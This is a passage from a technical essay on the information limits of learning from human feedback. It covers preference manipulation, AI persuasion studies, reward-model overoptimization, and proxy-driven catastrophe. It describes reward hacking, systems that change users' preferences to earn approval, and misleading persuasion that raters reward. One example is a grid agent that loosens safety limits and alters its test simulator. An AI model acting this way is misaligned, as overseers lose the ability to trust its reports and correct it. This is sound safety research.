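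The capacity bound assumes that the target was fixed before the first answer. Suppose Bob's preference is one of a million equally likely ones, so identifying it takes about 20 bits. A learner picks one at random and persuades Bob to adopt it. The learner now has about 20 bits of information about Bob's new preference, but none of them came from Bob. The bound still applies to his original preference, and the learner has no information about that. A good match between a system and its users therefore doesn't show that the system has learned from them, unless someone recorded what they wanted before they used it.

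Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for such systems and find drawbacks in all of them.

| What the system aims for | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Approval at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Approval of everything by the person's final preferences | Ignores what the person wanted before the system influenced them |
| Approval by the person's initial preferences | Can keep people from changing their minds |
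| Approval by the preferences people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people develop better ones |
| Approval at each moment, with no influence on preferences | May leave little to do except nothing |
| Approval of the next step only | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Approval by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
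| A result that every possible version of the person prefers to inaction | Doing nothing may be the only option |

They compare standard RLHF for language models to the second objective in the table, because people judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have influenced them.

A fixed record of someone's initial preferences removes the system's most direct incentive to change them, but it can cause other problems. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the system recorded his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy videos and try to convert him back if he lost interest. Some influence is also welcome. People use tutors and therapists because they want to change, and a system that never affected its users' preferences couldn't do either job well.

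### How far conversations move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In one experiment, elite debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something else. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking with an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

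The AI systems' advantage in changing opinions seems to come from how much information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply on average, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to writing at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI. Developers could limit how much a model writes to its raters, but raters would then see less of the evidence they need to judge a complicated answer.

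People were also bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that people who talked to a model that argued for a conspiracy theory rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model argued against one. A reward based on such ratings would favor the misleading model. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

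Persuasion is much weaker when the topic rarely comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their opinion on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, these covert arguments had moved support for a specific proposal by 1 percentage point (95 percent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

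The difference arose partly because 40 percent of the people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features that encouraged conversations about economics. The people who encountered it usually saw only a few brief mentions. On a broader scale of opinion, the covert arguments had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. If the whole covert effect came from the 60 percent who encountered the argument, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

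Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the strong effects seen in studies haven't appeared in the real world. This is somewhat reassuring about everyday chatbot use, but less so about raters, who have to read the model's output on the subject they are judging. In another experiment, which is closer to the raters' situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced view or favored social media without saying so. The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect was 0.10 three weeks later.

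In both studies, the systems followed instructions to persuade. The researchers didn't train them on people's reactions, so the results show how far people can be persuaded, but not how readily reward training would produce the same methods.

Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A developer could therefore give raters long breaks or replace them regularly, though it would lose experienced people. This would counter changes in raters' opinions, but not answers that mislead people the first time they read them.

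## Optimising a goal that is known only in part

A learner with too few bits about its target still has to act, so in practice it pursues a proxy, a goal that matches the target in some respects and omits or distorts others. The damage depends on how strongly the learner optimises the proxy and on what the proxy leaves out.

### Goods that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot whose proxy covers only some of the things a person cares about. More of each is better, but they all draw on shared resources, so at some point more of one means less of another. The robot keeps increasing the proxy indefinitely.

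Suppose a recommendation system affects ad revenue, A, and its users' well-being, B. The total value is A + B, but the proxy measures only A. Limited resources keep B at or below 10 − A²/10, so each further unit of revenue lowers the maximum well-being by more than the last.

| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
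| 30 | −80 | −50 |

The true value rises at first, but beyond a revenue of 5 it falls while the proxy keeps rising, until well-being reaches its lowest possible level. If that level is 0, the system ends where it started, but if it is −80, users would have been far better off without the system.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, everything the proxy omits is at its minimum there. The loss exceeds any given size if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must be impossible or bad overall, which is typically true when each good brings diminishing returns. Second, something the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. In their example, a recommendation system affects revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy includes, continued optimisation eventually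 leaves people worse off than at the start.

Omitting a good can do harm even when that good has little weight. If well-being counted only a tenth as much in the example, the total value would start at 1 and rise to 22 as well-being was pushed down to −80. But the total would be back to 1 when well-being reached −990, and any further fall in well-being would take it below its starting value. The savings in information that rate-distortion theory allows for tolerating small errors therefore depend on the errors staying small while the learner optimizes.

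One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything the proxy omits, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, though, the robot couldn't act at all, because any increase in revenue reduces well-being.

The person can also update the proxy at intervals so that it always contains the goods that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, revenue belongs in the proxy until it reaches 5, and stopping there gives the maximum of 12.5. Updating is guaranteed to help only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. If the robot might sacrifice a lot of well-being for almost no revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

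Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state. At each update, the proxy contains the two goods with the highest and lowest marginal value, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. With 1,000 goods, there are about 500,000 possible pairs. If all are equally likely, identifying the right pair takes 19 bits, or at least 52 comparisons at 0.366 bits each. The person has to supply new information at every update.

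### Optimization measured in bits

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n outputs and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This moves the distribution of outputs away from the original by a relative entropy of at most

log n − (n − 1)/n nats

The derivation starts by ranking all possible outputs by score and giving each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). An ordinary output's position is uniformly distributed over this range. The best of n outputs falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of its position is nuⁿ⁻¹. The relative entropy is the average logarithm of this density, log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the relative entropy is log n − (n − 1)/n.

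| n | Largest shift in bits | Largest chance of beating an ordinary output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 91% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 14.4 | 99.998% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is an upper limit. If a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, picking the best of n shifts the distribution by at most 1 bit, however large n is. The formula is accurate when every output is very unlikely, as with long texts. The same paper gives the limit in the last column, n/(n + 1).

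Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* uses a related measure, how unlikely a random choice is to do at least as well. An output in the best thousandth has 10 bits of optimization. Best-of-1,000 shifts the distribution by slightly less than 10 bits because 37 percent of the time none of the 1,000 samples is in the best thousandth.

These bits measure how selective the choice is, regardless of whether it favors the right outputs. A reward model with random parameters, trained on no human answers, can shift the outputs by the same 8.5 bits but contains no information about the target.

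Conversely, a single bit about the target can direct a large shift. Suppose people want one of two outputs, each of which the original model writes once in a million times, and one bit settles which. A policy that always writes the wanted output is 20 bits away from the original. In general,

average shift = I(V; output) + shift of the average policy

where V is the target and the average policy mixes the policies for all possible targets. In this case, 20 = 1 + 19. An output can therefore carry no more information about the target than the average shift, but it may carry much less.

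Choosing the best of 1,000 samples shifts each response by up to 8.5 bits, or up to 85,000 bits over 10,000 responses. The reward model used to choose them may contain only 3,660 bits from people, but those same bits guide every choice, so subtracting one total from the other does not show whether the learner has enough information.

### True reward rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how optimizing a learned reward affects the true reward. The study used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people because human labels would have cost too much. This model's scores counted as the true reward, and smaller reward models learned from its choices between pairs of outputs.

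As optimization increased, the true reward first rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. For best-of-n, the change in true reward followed

gain = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the relative entropy, and α and β depend on the reward model and its data. By this formula, the gain peaks at a quarter of the relative entropy at which it would be back to zero. The researchers chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

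Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve but moved much further from the original model for the same gain. In theory, it need not move further. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that for a simplified model that picks each token independently, best-of-n and the ideal result of reinforcement learning become equivalent as outputs get longer. But real training can change outputs in ways that don't affect reward, so relative entropy is a poor way to compare the two methods.

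The amount of preference data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced its decline. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. This is what one would expect if the reward models lacked information rather than training time.

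Missing information alone doesn't explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the learned score is the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing outputs with higher scores then raises the true reward, on average, by half as much as the score, so the true reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Cao's claim that a model ends up fitting the quirks of its channel describes a similar process. The labels in Gao and colleagues' experiment contained no mistakes, so the experiment leaves out the errors of real raters and any effect of persuading them.

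Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula used for reinforcement learning to methods that train directly on comparisons. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and notes that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

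### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true rewards of different outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the shift from the original policy,

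gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log (1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of outputs that suit a given request. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, of which about 2pM suit the request. The learner knows nothing about any others, so it can do no better than pick the best of these. The best of N normally distributed values is, on average, at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean.

If every output suits the request, this limit is 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million. Doubling the first figure would take about 8 trillion comparisons. Under the capacity bound, information can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, but in this model most of that information concerns outputs the learner will never choose.

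Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest true reward grew roughly with √(log M), which explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well. M and √M fitted much worse. When simulated noise reversed a third of the labels, √(log M) still explained about 95 percent of the variation. They haven't yet tested the formula with human labels or with models trained by reinforcement learning.

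They recommend letting K grow with log(pM). For 10,000 relevant comparisons, this is a shift of about 9 nats, or 13 bits. But their proof also shows that a learner can optimise without limit and without doing harm if it scores each output by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Such a learner gives an average score to outputs it knows nothing about, so it doesn't favour them. In this model, a shortage of bits limits the gain, and harm arises only if the learner overrates outputs it knows too little about.

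### An argument for catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. A robot that moves at random will probably just fall over, but a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal could rearrange the whole world to suit it, and people would almost certainly find the result terrible.

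They prove that to keep the average outcome above a safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least

D / p bits

about the true reward. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes that chance highest. D grows with the gap between the threshold and the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. If these are 0.5 and 0.01 on a scale with a maximum of 1, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or 6.4 million comparisons at 0.366 bits each. The number is so large because most outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to identify acceptable alternatives for a huge number of situations. If p is one in a thousand, 6,400 comparisons could be enough.

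The theorem assumes that the agent can't infer the value of one outcome from the value of any other. An extended version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Language models can generalize much more broadly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that runs a power grid is rewarded for having few outages, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator that tests its code. The instruction "don't weaken safety checks" would rule out both, along with many other outcomes that have little else in common.

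Marklund and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues use similar mathematics but make different assumptions about outcomes nobody has judged. Aouad and colleagues assume these outcomes are average, which is plausible for an assistant choosing among its own ordinary answers. Marklund and colleagues assume that the outcomes strong optimization reaches are far worse on average than those of ordinary behavior, which is more plausible for an agent that can bring about unprecedented situations.

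Even in the pessimistic model, a little information can help if the agent optimizes only moderately. For any number of bits above zero, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure give a better result on average than acting without information. The only condition is that policies that look equally good beforehand can differ in value. Marklund and colleagues call this result "Goldilocks' Law".

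### How much one bit can unlock

A learner can direct more bits of optimization than it observes, so even a few observed bits can help it achieve a lot. Suppose a channel can carry a million bits, but only for someone who enters the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while a sender who knows it gets a million bits through. The 50 bits let the sender choose which million-bit message arrives, even though they don't contain that message.

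This is compatible with a theorem in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, although the two seem to conflict. Under the theorem, each bit a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that bit. Entropy measures only how uncertain the outcome is, and a sender without the password is already almost certain to get nothing through. The password hardly changes that uncertainty, but it greatly increases the number of outcomes the sender can bring about.

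Since a pretrained model already contains a great deal of knowledge, the few bits in human feedback may be enough for a very good result. For the same reason, a few missing bits can ruin the result, for instance if a capable agent needed them to determine which of two opposite goals to pursue.

### Rare cases with high stakes

Feedback contains little information about rare cases, and optimisation can make them much more common. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful kind of answer once in 100,000 times. A set of 10,000 pairwise comparisons has an 82 percent chance of including no such answer. If the reward model happens to give these answers its highest scores, picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will select a harmful one whenever the 1,000 include one, which happens 1 percent of the time. If each harmful answer does 1,000 units of harm, the average harm is 10 units per selected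 answer. This exceeds the average gain from picking the best of 1,000 ordinary answers, which is at most 3.2 units if their value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit.

A developer can limit this damage without knowing which answers are harmful. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely as before, so it multiplies the average harm by at most n. With n = 10, the average harm in the example is at most 0.1 units, and the gain can still be as high as 1.5.

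New feedback on the optimized model's own answers also helps. If 1 percent of the answers are harmful, a check of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one harmful answer. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh labels in k rounds would raise the final true reward by βd log k, if α and β stay the same from round to round. But new labels don't help if raters overlook the harm, or if the dangerous situation arises only after release.

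### Learners that ask or hold back

A learner can also take its own uncertainty into account. Suppose it assigns probabilities of 90 and 10 percent to two possible targets, and an action is worth 10 under the first and −200 under the second. The action's expected value is −11, so a learner that weighs both targets will do nothing, which is worth 0, while one that treats the more likely target as certain will act.

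The learner can do better by asking a person first. If the person's answer is wrong 16 percent of the time and the learner acts only when told to go ahead, the expected value rises to 4.4, minus the penalty for asking. The answer carries only 0.14 bits about the target. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask its designer about outcomes it is unsure of and keep updating its proxy, since their theorem covers only a proxy fixed in advance. In language model training, researchers have built uncertainty estimates into the reward, one of several remedies listed in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026).

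How cautious such a learner is depends on the probabilities it assigns. If it had given the second target a probability of 0.1 percent, it would have expected the action to be worth 9.8. Even a perfectly reliable answer could then have raised the expected value by only 0.2, so the learner would have acted without asking if asking reduced the value by more than that.
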